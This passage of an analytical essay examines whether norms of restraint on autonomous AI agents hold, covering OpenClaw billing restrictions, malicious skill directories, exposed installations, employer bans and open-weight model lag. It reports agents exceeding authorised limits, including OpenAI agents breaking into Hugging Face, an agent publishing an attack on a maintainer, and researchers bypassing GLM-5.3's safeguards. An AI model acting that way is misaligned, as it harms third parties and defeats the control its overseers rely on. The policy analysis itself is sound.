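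The rules therefore mostly protect the maintainers who wrote them. Maintainers are short of time, and AI has made it easy to send them plausible code that they must still check. This fits the theory that close-knit groups develop norms that serve their own members. So a project could stop objecting to agents if their code improved, even if the agents became more dangerous to everyone else.

Five projects, including the terminal program Ghostty, let maintainers exempt trusted contributors from their rules on AI tools. These exemptions fit the aim of saving reviewers' time better than they fit a belief that nobody should use autonomous agents.

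Projects that make agents can have even looser rules. The coding agent OpenCode and the agent framework Agno both permit AI contributions, and Robles and German found no stated penalties in either policy. The agent toolkit pi-mono accepts AI-written code if a person fully understands it, and OpenClaw welcomes AI-assisted changes. These are only four examples, but they suggest that a builder who annoys Matplotlib's maintainers can find other developers who will welcome the same conduct.

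The 209 policies cannot be used to estimate how common each position is, because the proportions depend heavily on where the policies were collected. Robles and German took some of them from an earlier study by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in only 118 of the 1,000 GitHub repositories with the most stars. Of those policies, 69% allowed AI. The rest came from a list that volunteers had compiled for a debate about such policies, and 36% of the projects on it prohibited AI.

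Even projects with some rules may lack a system for applying them. In *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 50 GitHub repositories and found that none had a project-wide system for deciding what evidence an AI-assisted contribution needs and who should check it. They designed one and tested it with 15 reviewers, who identified a contribution's exact risk category in 37 of 38 cases with the new materials and 15 of 37 without them. The group was small and the researchers were testing their own design, but the large gap suggests that clearer paperwork could help volunteers recognise a breach.

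All of these policies govern what enters a project, but none stops someone from building an agent, running it or sending it elsewhere. A refusal matters to an operator who wants their agent's code in Matplotlib, because it removes most of the gain. It matters much less to someone who wants to observe what the agent will do, and who may find a dramatic refusal the most interesting result.

### Safety policies at agent projects

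A better measure of restraint would be whether agent projects do more about their own safety after a scandal. The closest thing to a baseline is the AI Agent Index, a survey of public information about agents by researchers from several universities. Casper, Bailey and colleagues published the first edition in 2025. It covered 67 systems and found a formal safety policy for about a fifth of them.

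Staufer, Feng and colleagues examined 30 prominent agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Developers may run tests without publishing them, so these figures measure disclosure rather than safety. The two editions also covered different systems and asked somewhat different questions, so comparing them would not show whether practice had improved.

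Both editions include many products from established companies, so they are a poor guide to what independent builders do. Hobbyists probably publish formal policies even less often, since they have no compliance staff or corporate customers asking for documents. But a hobby project can have a useful safeguard without a policy. Auto-GPT, for example, asked for approval before each command, and anyone could confirm this by running it.

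No one seems to have directly tested whether disapproval changes what builders do. Researchers could sample independent agent projects, record which ones require approval, isolate the agent or disclose its identity by default, and check the same projects again after an incident such as the attack on Shambaugh. If 20 of 100 projects required approval before the incident and 35 did afterwards, disapproval might explain the change, but so might fear of lawsuits or new rules from a model supplier.

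For now, the company figures are the only standard hobbyists can see. A builder who looked at the 30 agents in the index would find that most of their developers publish no safety results. On Bicchieri's account, that would give the builder less reason to publish any.

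## Whether suppliers and platforms can hold a line

A company that supplies an agent's model can stop answering the agent's requests, while other developers can only disapprove. In 2026 Anthropic and Google both restricted people who ran OpenClaw on their models. OpenClaw began to screen the skills in its public directory, and some employers told staff to keep the software off work computers. These organisations all controlled something that builders or operators wanted, though they didn't all act to make agents safer.

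### Anthropic's subscriptions

An OpenClaw operator could pay for Claude in two ways. With an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to the model, the operator paid for every token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word. With a subscription, the operator paid a flat monthly fee for use up to a limit. The subscription was far cheaper for an agent that ran all day.

Anthropic changed its consumer terms in February 2026 to forbid people from using a subscription login in any outside tool. On 3 April, it announced that subscriptions would stop covering OpenClaw the next day and that other outside tools would follow. It told customers in an email that "these tools put an outsized strain on our systems", as quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026). Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said the subscriptions had not been built for such heavy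 use. According to The Indian Express' *‘First they copy…’ OpenClaw creator hits back at Anthropic policy* (2026), he attributed the decision to "engineering constraints" and said he had personally submitted changes to make OpenClaw use Claude more efficiently. Neither the email nor Cherny cited safety as a reason.

The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) claims that one agent running for a full day could use $1,000 to $5,000 of model access at API prices, while the top individual subscription cost $200 a month. It gives no source for that range, which probably describes exceptionally heavy use. But an agent can keep sending requests without waiting for a person to read each answer, so Anthropic was plausibly losing money on its heaviest users.

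Anthropic raised the price of running OpenClaw on Claude but did not block it. Operators could still use the API. Subscribers could also keep their Claude login and buy extra usage, at a discount of up to 30% if they paid in advance, and they got a one-time credit worth a month's fee. An operator willing to pay could run the same agent with the same permissions.

Peter Steinberger said that he and Dave Morin, an OpenClaw board member, had tried to talk Anthropic out of the change and had delayed it by a week. He accused the company of copying OpenClaw's popular features and then shutting out open source. He had joined OpenAI two months earlier, so he was hardly a neutral critic, but Anthropic had a competing product, Claude Code, which stayed within the subscriptions. The capacity shortage may have been real, and the change may also have suited Anthropic commercially.

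### How long the line lasted

The restriction began to loosen within weeks.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did | What it meant for a subscriber using OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| February | Banned subscription logins in other tools | Connecting OpenClaw this way broke the terms |
| 4 April | Stopped subscriptions covering OpenClaw | They had to buy extra usage or an API key |
| By 21 April | Told OpenClaw that it could use Claude through Anthropic's own command-line program | The subscription covered OpenClaw again by this route |
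| May | Announced a separate monthly credit for outside tools, starting on 15 June | They would pay API prices once the credit ran out |
| 15 June | Paused the credit plan | The subscription still covered OpenClaw |
| 7 October | Added monthly API credits to some plans | They got some API use on top of the subscription |

clawdbytes (2026), a small blog about OpenClaw, dates the April reversal and describes it as a clarification. It was a confusing one. On the forum Hacker News, Steinberger, posting as steipete, wrote that Cherny had publicly allowed command-line use but that Anthropic was still blocking requests containing parts of OpenClaw's standard instructions. Some users had found ways round the block. Steinberger said he would not do the same.

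More importantly for restraint, he said in the same comment that he had changed OpenClaw's defaults to turn off features that use a lot of tokens, such as the half-hourly heartbeat, when it used Claude through the command line.

The heartbeat was an obvious thing to cut, since an operator who pays by the token has a reason to want an agent that waits for instructions. An agent that wakes every 30 minutes has 1,440 heartbeats in a 30-day month. Suppose each one sends the model 10,000 tokens and gets 200 back. At the prices The Next Web gives for Claude Sonnet 4.6, $3 per million tokens sent and $15 per million received, each heartbeat costs 3.3 cents, and the month costs about $47.50 even if the agent never finds anything to do. The token counts are invented, and discounts for repeated text would lower the bill.

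Anthropic's limits on use therefore led OpenClaw to make some agents less autonomous by default, which a professional norm might have struggled to achieve. But operators could turn the heartbeat back on, and the change applied only to this way of using Claude. Pricing also discourages constant activity rather than serious harm, which an agent can do in very few steps. The Next Web estimates that a typical task would cost between $0.50 and $2 under the new billing. That price would have deterred hardly anyone from letting an agent write an article attacking Scott Shambaugh.

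The credit announced in May would have ranged from $20 a month on the cheapest paid plan to $200 for some enterprise customers. The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic would bill usage against the credit at full API rates, so heavy users would pay more than before, even though the credit looked like a concession. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* reported that critics filled the replies to the announcement, and some claimed they were moving to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered new business customers two free months of Codex. Angry customers often say they are leaving, and neither company published figures for how many did.

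Anthropic paused the plan on the day it was due to start, saying it was working to fit the plan better to how people used Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* (2026) suggests that the looming price war and Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public were bigger reasons. That is an inference, but a reasonable one, because it would have been a bad time to annoy customers.

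In October the company went further and gave some subscribers API credits. Soha's *Tin cực vui cho người dùng Claude* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, lists credits of $100 a month for the Max plan, $200 for Ultra and none for the cheaper Pro plan. Ordinary subscription limits have not changed, according to a note on Anthropic's support page *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*. Anthropic still has a narrower restriction, set out in its Claude Code documentation, which forbids outside developers from routing requests through subscribers' logins on subscribers' behalf.

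By November, OpenClaw's documentation page *Anthropic* explained how to connect Claude with either an API key or an existing Claude Code login. It also lists subscription options from OpenAI, Qwen, MiniMax and Z.AI. Operators can therefore spread their use over several suppliers, which leaves each with less control and a less complete view of what an agent is doing.

### Google's account suspensions

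Google acted earlier than Anthropic and more harshly. In February 2026, people who had connected OpenClaw to Antigravity, Google's coding tool, lost access to its Gemini models. They said they received no warning, and some reported losing Gmail too. The Indian Express' *Google bans Antigravity users over OpenClaw activity, cites surge in ‘malicious usage’* (2026) quotes Varun Mohan, who leads Antigravity, as saying a surge of "malicious usage" had badly degraded the service for other users.

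"Malicious" seems the wrong word for much of this usage. Mohan admitted that some of the affected people had not known they were breaking the terms. His complaint was much the same as Anthropic's, that people were "not using the product as intended" and that Google had limited capacity.

Steinberger called the suspensions "draconian" and said he would probably remove support for Antigravity from OpenClaw. Google then began automatically restoring every account it had banned over outside tools, according to a reply in *Gemini Disabled on Antigravity IDE, How to Restore Access?*, a thread on its developer forum. Another user in the thread said they had just been suspended for the same reason.

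*Reinstatement request*, also on Google's forum, describes how one suspended user responded. The user had removed Gemini from OpenClaw and moved a second coding tool from the subscription to Google's paid cloud service, where it kept using Gemini but was billed differently. This is a single case, and people who switched to a rival had no reason to write to Google about it.

Google could deter violations with an unusually large sanction, the loss of an account that can hold years of email, photographs and documents. In November, a developer posted a screenshot showing that Google had disabled his whole account, and others assumed that Antigravity was the cause. One wrote that after a ban from a rival "you just lose access to a coding tool, not your personal email". *Google Antigravity and Gemini Neon* (Copes, 2026) recounts that the suspension was a false alarm from Google's fraud detection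 and was unrelated to Antigravity. Google restored the account, but by then even developers who followed the rules were saying they were afraid to use their subscriptions.

On 1 December Google rewrote the terms. *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that someone who violates them can now lose only their access to Antigravity, and can appeal. Google also explicitly allowed developers to run Antigravity from inside other companies' tools, but according to Copes, it still forbids passing a subscription login to another tool. *Google 強調* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, connects the rules to subscribers who had redirected their allowance to OpenClaw.

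Google's experience suggests that a supplier can't make its penalties as severe as it likes. Harsh penalties frighten customers who have done nothing wrong, and those customers can leave. Automated suspensions for breaking a safety rule would have the same problem unless they were very accurate.

### From saving money to preventing harm

Anthropic and Google restricted OpenClaw to save capacity, which shows that a supplier can recognise and block some agent traffic, at least from people who make no effort to hide it. It doesn't show that suppliers could refuse to run dangerous agents, because Anthropic and Google were looking for a particular tool or login. Their checks would have flagged a careful operator using OpenClaw to sort email but missed someone harassing strangers with a homemade agent and an API key.

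The motive is also different. Suppose a subscriber pays $200 a month for computing that costs the supplier $500, while an API customer pays $500 for computing that costs $300. Turning away the subscriber saves the supplier $300, but turning away the API customer loses it $200, however dangerous their agent is. With these invented figures, the April decision saved money, whereas refusing the API customer on safety grounds would need another reason, such as fear of lawsuits or bad publicity, the staff's convictions, or a legal duty.

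The Decoder reported in June that the US government had ordered Anthropic to cut off non-US citizens' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Companies also write some safety rules themselves. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) adds controls for when Claude takes physical actions autonomously, and gathers its rules against fake accounts and other deceptive campaigns into one section. Anthropic says it had seen state media outlets and commercial firms use Claude to run networks of fake accounts, so it can detect at least some harmful conduct as well as conduct that costs it money.

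The same update contains commercial rules, including a ban on reselling subscriptions through outside services. According to the Russian-language report *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* (2026), Anthropic can respond to violations with warnings, slower access, suspension or a complete cut-off. It can apply the same penalties to breaches of safety and commercial rules, but outsiders can't tell whether it enforces both equally strictly.

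A supplier that refuses alone also loses customers to its rivals. Suppose 1,000 customers run unattended agents on one company's model, and the company makes $200 a month from each. If it bans unattended use and they all move to a competitor, it loses $200,000 a month and there are just as many unattended agents as before. If 300 of them decide moving is too much trouble and go back to approving each action, 300 fewer customers run unattended agents. The value of acting alone depends on how many customers stop and how many switch, and neither Anthropic nor Google has published those numbers.

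Safety refusals might be easier to sustain. Anthropic's April decision affected every subscriber who used OpenClaw, most of whom had presumably done no harm, and many were angry about the cost. A rule aimed at the few operators whose agents harass people would drive away far fewer customers, and rivals might be embarrassed to take those customers on. But a narrow rule needs better detection. The supplier has to judge what an agent is doing from its requests, and a single polite email may look identical to the first of 10,000 unwanted ones.

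The OpenClaw cases are therefore fairly good evidence that suppliers can influence builders, but poor evidence that they will do so when it costs them money. The cases also suggest that restrictions may not last. Anthropic had largely undone its April restriction by the end of that month, although it faced nothing worse than annoyed customers and a competitor's offers.

### Malicious skills

ClawHub, OpenClaw's own directory of skills, had a more direct reason to refuse people, because a malicious skill can steal passwords or other private data from an operator's computer.

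On 1 February 2026, Koi Security reported that it had examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341, about 12%, malicious. It attributed 335 of those to a single campaign. A few days later Snyk, another security company, published a scan of 3,984 skills from ClawHub and a second directory. Snyk confirmed malicious content in 76 skills, about 2%, through human review, and found at least one critical security problem in 13.4%.

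These figures differ partly because the companies looked at different collections and partly because they counted different things. A skill can have a critical problem without being malicious, for example if its author was careless with a password. Both companies sell security products, so they benefit from public alarm. And finding that 12% of the skills in the directory were malicious doesn't mean that 12% of installations were, since one attacker can upload hundreds of skills that few people install.

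On 7 February, OpenClaw announced a partnership with VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that checks files for malicious software, to scan the skills on ClawHub. When someone submits a skill, the system checks whether VirusTotal has already seen the same files. If it hasn't, VirusTotal analyses them, partly with a language model that describes what the skill does. ClawHub then approves the skill, adds a warning or blocks downloads, and rechecks approved skills daily.

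OpenClaw acknowledged that the scanning would miss some attacks. Conventional scanners look for harmful programs, but a skill is mostly written instructions, and ordinary sentences can lead an agent to do something harmful.

The closest available follow-up is Koi's updated count from 16 February, which found 824 malicious skills in a directory that had grown to more than 10,700. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled, while their share had fallen from about 12% to under 8%. That fall cannot be credited to the scanning, because the directory had nearly quadrupled and the share could have dropped only because many harmless skills were added. Nine days of scanning is also a short trial. A better test would have independent reviewers judge the skills submitted after scanning began, then check how many of the malicious ones ClawHub had blocked. No one seems to have published such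 a test.

However effective the scanning was, it required nothing from operators, who could keep installing skills as before and be somewhat safer. Attackers had to disguise their work better, open new accounts or distribute it elsewhere. ClawHub could keep screening without losing customers to a laxer directory, because almost nobody wants to install a skill that steals passwords.

Screening for autonomy would be much less popular than screening for malware. A skill that tells an agent to email strangers all night without asking contains no malicious software, and its user may want the agent to do exactly that. If ClawHub banned such skills, people could post the text on any website. Even if the directory has had some success against thieves, that would be little evidence that it could enforce a norm its own users dislike.

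### Counting exposed installations

Some OpenClaw operators left their agents open to attack even without installing a malicious skill. The control panel for the Gateway, OpenClaw's central program, is supposed to be private, but a configuration mistake can make it visible to anyone on the internet. Three companies that scan the internet published counts of exposed panels in early 2026.

| Who counted | When | What they counted | Result |
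|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | Web pages recognisable as the control panel, on one day | 21,639 |
| Bitsight | 27 January to 8 February | Separate installations seen at any time in the period | More than 30,000 |
| SecurityScorecard | 9 February | Exposed installations, first in a report and then on a live dashboard | 40,214, then more than 135,000 the same day |

SecurityScorecard's figure more than tripled in a day. Much of the increase probably reflects better coverage, because the company was still adding results from its scans. OpenClaw was also growing very quickly, so later counts should be higher, but growth can't explain such a large increase in one day.

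The length of a scan also affects the count, because home internet connections often change address. If 1,000 computers each changed address every four days, a scan that counted addresses over 12 days could find 3,000 installations, while a one-day scan would find 1,000. Cloud servers mostly keep their addresses, so the error would be smaller for them.

Censys noted that visitors normally needed a secret token to use the exposed control panels it found. Its count therefore shows how many operators had made their agents reachable, but a stranger could have taken over fewer of those agents. Older copies with known security faults were at greater risk.

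The Next Web wrote in April, without giving a source, that more than 135,000 copies of OpenClaw were running when Anthropic changed its subscriptions. The number matches SecurityScorecard's from two months earlier, so it may be the same figure with a different meaning. If so, it is a poor estimate of how many agents were running, because it leaves out every operator who had configured the software properly.

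In these counts, tens of thousands of operators had broken the norm of isolation by exposing their own agents to strangers, though they gained nothing from it. Most had probably made a mistake or didn't know the risk, and disapproval and penalties do little to prevent that. Safer defaults and clear warnings are more promising. China's industry ministry told organisations to check their copies, as described earlier, but no published count tracks the same installations over time to show whether their operators fixed them.

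### Bans at work

Employers had more control, because they own the computers. Wired reported in February 2026 that an executive at Meta had told his team to keep OpenClaw off their usual work laptops or risk losing their jobs. Jason Grad, who runs the internet company Massive, warned his staff about it on 26 January, before any of them had installed it. At Valere, a software company whose clients include universities, an employee recommended OpenClaw on the company's internal chat, and the president replied that it was strictly banned. The South Korean technology companies Naver, Kakao and Karrot also reportedly restricted it.

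They were worried about their own data. An agent with access to an engineer's laptop might reach customers' records or the company's code, and a stranger might trick it into handing them over.

These employers were well placed to meet the deterrence condition. A company can often detect what staff install on its computers, and employees who are only curious about a tool have little reason to risk their salary for it. The bans probably worked on work devices, but the evidence is what managers said they had ordered, and nobody measured compliance.

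Two of the companies that banned OpenClaw later allowed isolated testing. About a week after Valere's ban, its chief executive, Guy Pistone, let a research team run the software on an old computer, cut off from the company's systems, to find its weaknesses and possible fixes. Massive, which had warned its staff about OpenClaw, tested it on isolated cloud machines and then released a commercial product that lets OpenClaw agents use its web-browsing service.

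The employers' bans changed the behaviour of people whom OpenClaw's maintainers could not have disciplined. The employers were acting in their own interest, to keep a risky program away from their data, and had no evident objection to autonomous agents as such. Because the bans covered work devices, an employee could comply and still run OpenClaw on a personal laptop.

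## Whether restraint at the laboratories survives independent builders

An engineer at a frontier laboratory who refuses to work on highly autonomous agents will probably hear that somebody else will build them anyway. If this replacement argument is right, the engineer sacrifices something by refusing but protects nobody. Independent builders seem to strengthen the argument, because they released Auto-GPT and OpenClaw without needing any laboratory's agreement.

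But the argument depends on how capable the replacement agents are and how soon they arrive, not just on whether others will build them. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents would do 100 units of harm over the next few years if the laboratories carried on, and 95 if they held back. Restraint would then prevent only 5 units and be nearly futile. If the replacements came later or worked less well, harm under restraint might be only 60 units, and restraint would prevent 40.

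### Who can replace a laboratory

One person can write an agent framework that takes the place of a laboratory's, as happened with BabyAGI and OpenClaw. Hobbyists would therefore have had agent frameworks even if every laboratory had refused to write them.

One person can't train a replacement for a laboratory's model, because training takes far too much computing. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026. A good home graphics card that sustained 100 trillion operations a second would need about 1,800 years to do the same. Epoch AI's more speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 is about 11 times higher.

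Only other companies with thousands of chips can build a replacement for a frontier model. Several of them publish their weights, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) in China and Amazon in the United States. Independent builders can use those weights in any framework. One company's release is enough to supply everybody, so the unilateralist's curse applies here too. But the group is small, and its members have managers, employees and governments that could influence them. They may also show some restraint of their own. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, Z.ai delayed its GLM-5.3 model by two weeks for additional safety testing before launching it in August 2026.

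### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure the lag between open and closed models by the age of the closed model that an open one has matched. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses this method with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Edwards and Emberson took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better.

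Others used different tests. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro partly on private tests and later assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch's index for cyber skills. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models.

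| Who measured, in 2026 | Open-weight model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, with some private tests | About 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May | The best available each day | General index | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Overall, and cyber separately | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
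| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | About 3 months |

The disagreement is partly about what counts as catching up. Edwards and Emberson's four-month lag becomes six months if the open model's central estimate has to be higher than the closed model's. The lag also depends on the date, because it grows every day until the next open release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. On that day Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

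The choice of tests probably matters more. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind, compared with eight in CAISI's. Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, but this doesn't help it with questions the developers have never seen. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often use outside hosts, some of which may serve a degraded copy of the model. Epoch AI accepts that its figure may be too low, partly because the laboratories don't release everything they have.

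The shorter estimates are also less reliable for agents, which have to complete long tasks. On 70 short hacking tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, so it got only about as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. But one would expect a larger gap on long tasks, because small differences in reliability compound.

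Open-weight models are closer to the frontier as coding agents. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.3 came second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a benchmark of difficult software projects. The result shows that an open-weight model can work as a serious coding agent, but it doesn't show how GLM-5.3 would do inside OpenClaw or Hermes Agent, because the testers ran it inside Claude Code, Anthropic's own framework. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model in early 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that people pay Anthropic for.

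A replacement for a frontier model seems to arrive three to eight months later, and the upper half of that range is more plausible for long agent tasks. The delay could grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* forecasts nine months, because Chinese developers are losing access to the best chips.

### At home or on a rented machine

A hobbyist who downloads a model also has to run it. The memory that the weights take up, in bytes, is

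parameters × bits ÷ 8

where "bits" is the number of binary digits that store each parameter. People often compress models to 4 bits, which usually costs some quality. A model with 30 billion parameters then needs 30 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 15 billion bytes, or 15 GB, which fits on a good gaming card. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, roughly the scale of Amazon's Ergo, needs 525 GB. That would fill 22 gaming cards with 24 GB each, or nearly fill two of Nvidia's Rubin data-centre chips, which have 288 GB each. The agent's working history takes up more memory on top.

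Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. This makes them faster, but a hobbyist's machine still needs quick access to all the weights.

The leading public model is much more capable than models that people can run at home. Tom's Hardware reports that on Artificial Analysis's main index, Claude Fable 5.2, the leading public model, scores 65, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47, and Qwen 3.8-27B, which people can run at home, scores 20. By the formula above, Qwen's 27 billion parameters need 13.5 GB. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that models that fit on consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year or less. The delay may have changed since then, but the finding suggests that home users eventually get most of what the laboratories have now.

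Anyone who wants a stronger open model sooner can cheaply rent a machine or pay a host to run it. AISI estimated that a long hacking run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

But builders who rent hosting for an open model still depend on a supplier, though one with less control over them than Anthropic or Google, since many companies can host the same model. Builders who want no supplier at all have to run the model themselves, and most of them will have to make do with something like Qwen.

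### If the leaders paused

The replacement argument seems strongest when applied to a pause. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the leading score on its index was rising by about 14 points a year. At that pace, a four-month lag is worth

14 × 4 ÷ 12 ≈ 4.7 points

If the leading laboratories stopped improving their models for four months and the followers kept improving theirs at the same pace, the followers would catch up. Builders could then download a model as good as any the laboratories had.

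Edwards and Emberson's direct measurement of the gap makes this look less likely, though. They found an average gap of 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11, which would take about seven months to close at 14 points a year. This is longer than their four-month figure mainly because that figure counts an open model as having caught up when it is probably still slightly worse. During a four-month pause, followers would gain 4.7 points, leaving them 3.3 points behind.

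Restraint at the laboratories might also slow other developers. One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a better one. If the better model stops improving, there is less to learn from it. An April 2026 White House memorandum, quoted in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026), accuses foreign developers of distilling models without permission and says the resulting models do not match the originals' full performance. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation, according to Tom's Hardware.

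Some evidence fits the accusation. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Moonshot's model significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation. A model trained mostly on copied answers might do well on familiar tasks and badly on the hardest ones. But Lebovic argues that the claim of inferiority no longer consistently holds, citing the cyber skills of GLM-5.1, another Z.ai model, as a counterexample.

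If a pause by the leaders cut the followers' pace in half, to 7 points a year, the followers would gain only 2.3 points in four months and would need almost 14 months to close the full 8. But a pause in the United States might also free up chips, money and researchers that a follower could use to speed up. Nobody has seen all the leading laboratories pause for long, so the followers' response is mostly guesswork. A short pause by one laboratory would change very little in either direction, since two weeks of progress at the followers' usual pace is only about half a point.

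### Models that builders never get

A laboratory can also hold back a finished model from general release. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) with little human help. It gave the model to selected organisations that defend software. Anthropic reports that these organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

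Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about four months later. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on a benchmark of flaws in Google's Chrome browser, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anyone with the weights can also alter the model so that it refuses less.

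This is the clearest real case of replacement, and it partly supports both sides. Anthropic's restraint kept the capability from independent builders for less than six months. But it let defenders look for flaws first, which they could not have done if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April. How much this helped depends on how many of the 10,000 flaws were fixed in time.

Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits when people worry about open ones. Near-equal scores on one benchmark may also exaggerate how close GLM-5.3 came to the frontier. According to The Straits Times, the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten attacks in a separate assessment, though the scenarios were not identical.

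OpenAI held back for a different reason. In July 2026, some of its own agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. The next month the company said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and in late September it announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) then reported that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

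One company's internal decision therefore kept GPT-6.1 Astra from all independent builders, including OpenClaw operators who would have ignored any norm. Operators can restore a feature that OpenClaw's maintainers delete, because the old code is public, but they can't get a model that a laboratory keeps on its own servers unless somebody steals it.

The restraint did not last long. By late November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and one of its researchers was advertising access for $20 a month. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the new model seemed "pretty misaligned" and commonly did more than users had asked for. This is one critic's early impression, but if he is right, builders got much the same problem a couple of months later.

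The training pauses had even less direct effect on builders, who could still use the models they were already using. The pauses mainly affected the laboratory's own agents. This still counts against the replacement argument, because a hobbyist would have struggled to replace what OpenAI was running in July. If the most capable agents are inside laboratories, staff who insist on better isolation there can prevent harm that no independent builder can yet cause.

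### Ideas that travel the other way

Independent builders might undermine the laboratories' restraint without replacing anything, by giving the laboratories ideas and showing that there is demand. When Peter Steinberger joined OpenAI, Sam Altman praised his ideas about "very smart agents interacting with each other". Altman added, "We expect this will quickly become core to our product offerings", according to Help Net Security's *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI*.

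Chief executives tend to praise new hires, but other evidence also suggests that the laboratories took OpenClaw seriously. Steinberger wrote on his blog, steipete, that he got access to unreleased research while talking to the major laboratories. He also complained that Anthropic copied OpenClaw's features, which would be further evidence if true.

OpenClaw is much less likely to have made the laboratories want to build agents at all. Anthropic had released Claude Code in February 2025, nine months before OpenClaw appeared, and Auto-GPT had taken its loop from published research. The hobbyists' contribution was probably to show that many people would put up with security problems and awkward setup to have an agent that was always on and answered in their usual chat app. A product manager who had been arguing with cautious colleagues about such a feature could now point to OpenClaw as evidence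 of demand.

In the deterrence condition, a laboratory gains more from abandoning restraint once hobbyists have shown that a feature would make a lot of money. This makes the norm harder to keep, but in a different way from the replacement argument. An engineer who says "others will build it anyway" is claiming that refusing makes no difference. Here refusing may make a large difference, because the laboratory could bring the feature to far more people with a better model. Steinberger wanted the newest models for his next agent, and he could not build those models at home.

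### Which harms need a frontier model

If open-weight models trail the laboratories' models by a few months, restraint at the laboratories might delay a capability by about that long. Whether the delay protects anyone depends on how capable an agent must be to do a particular kind of harm. Once open-weight models are capable enough to do it, further restraint at the laboratories can't remove the capability, because people already have copies on their computers.

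Breaking into a large network without help still seems to require a frontier model. The attacker's agent has to plan and carry out dozens of steps. GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through AISI's simulated attack, even though the network had no active defenders. Real companies have people and software watching for intruders, so a weak agent would probably do worse against them. GLM-5.3 is better but completed only a minority of Irregular's scenarios. For this kind of harm, the laboratories' restraint can give defenders several months to prepare. The same may be true of other severe harms that require rare expertise, but most of this evidence is about hacking, and AISI warns against using it to judge other abilities.

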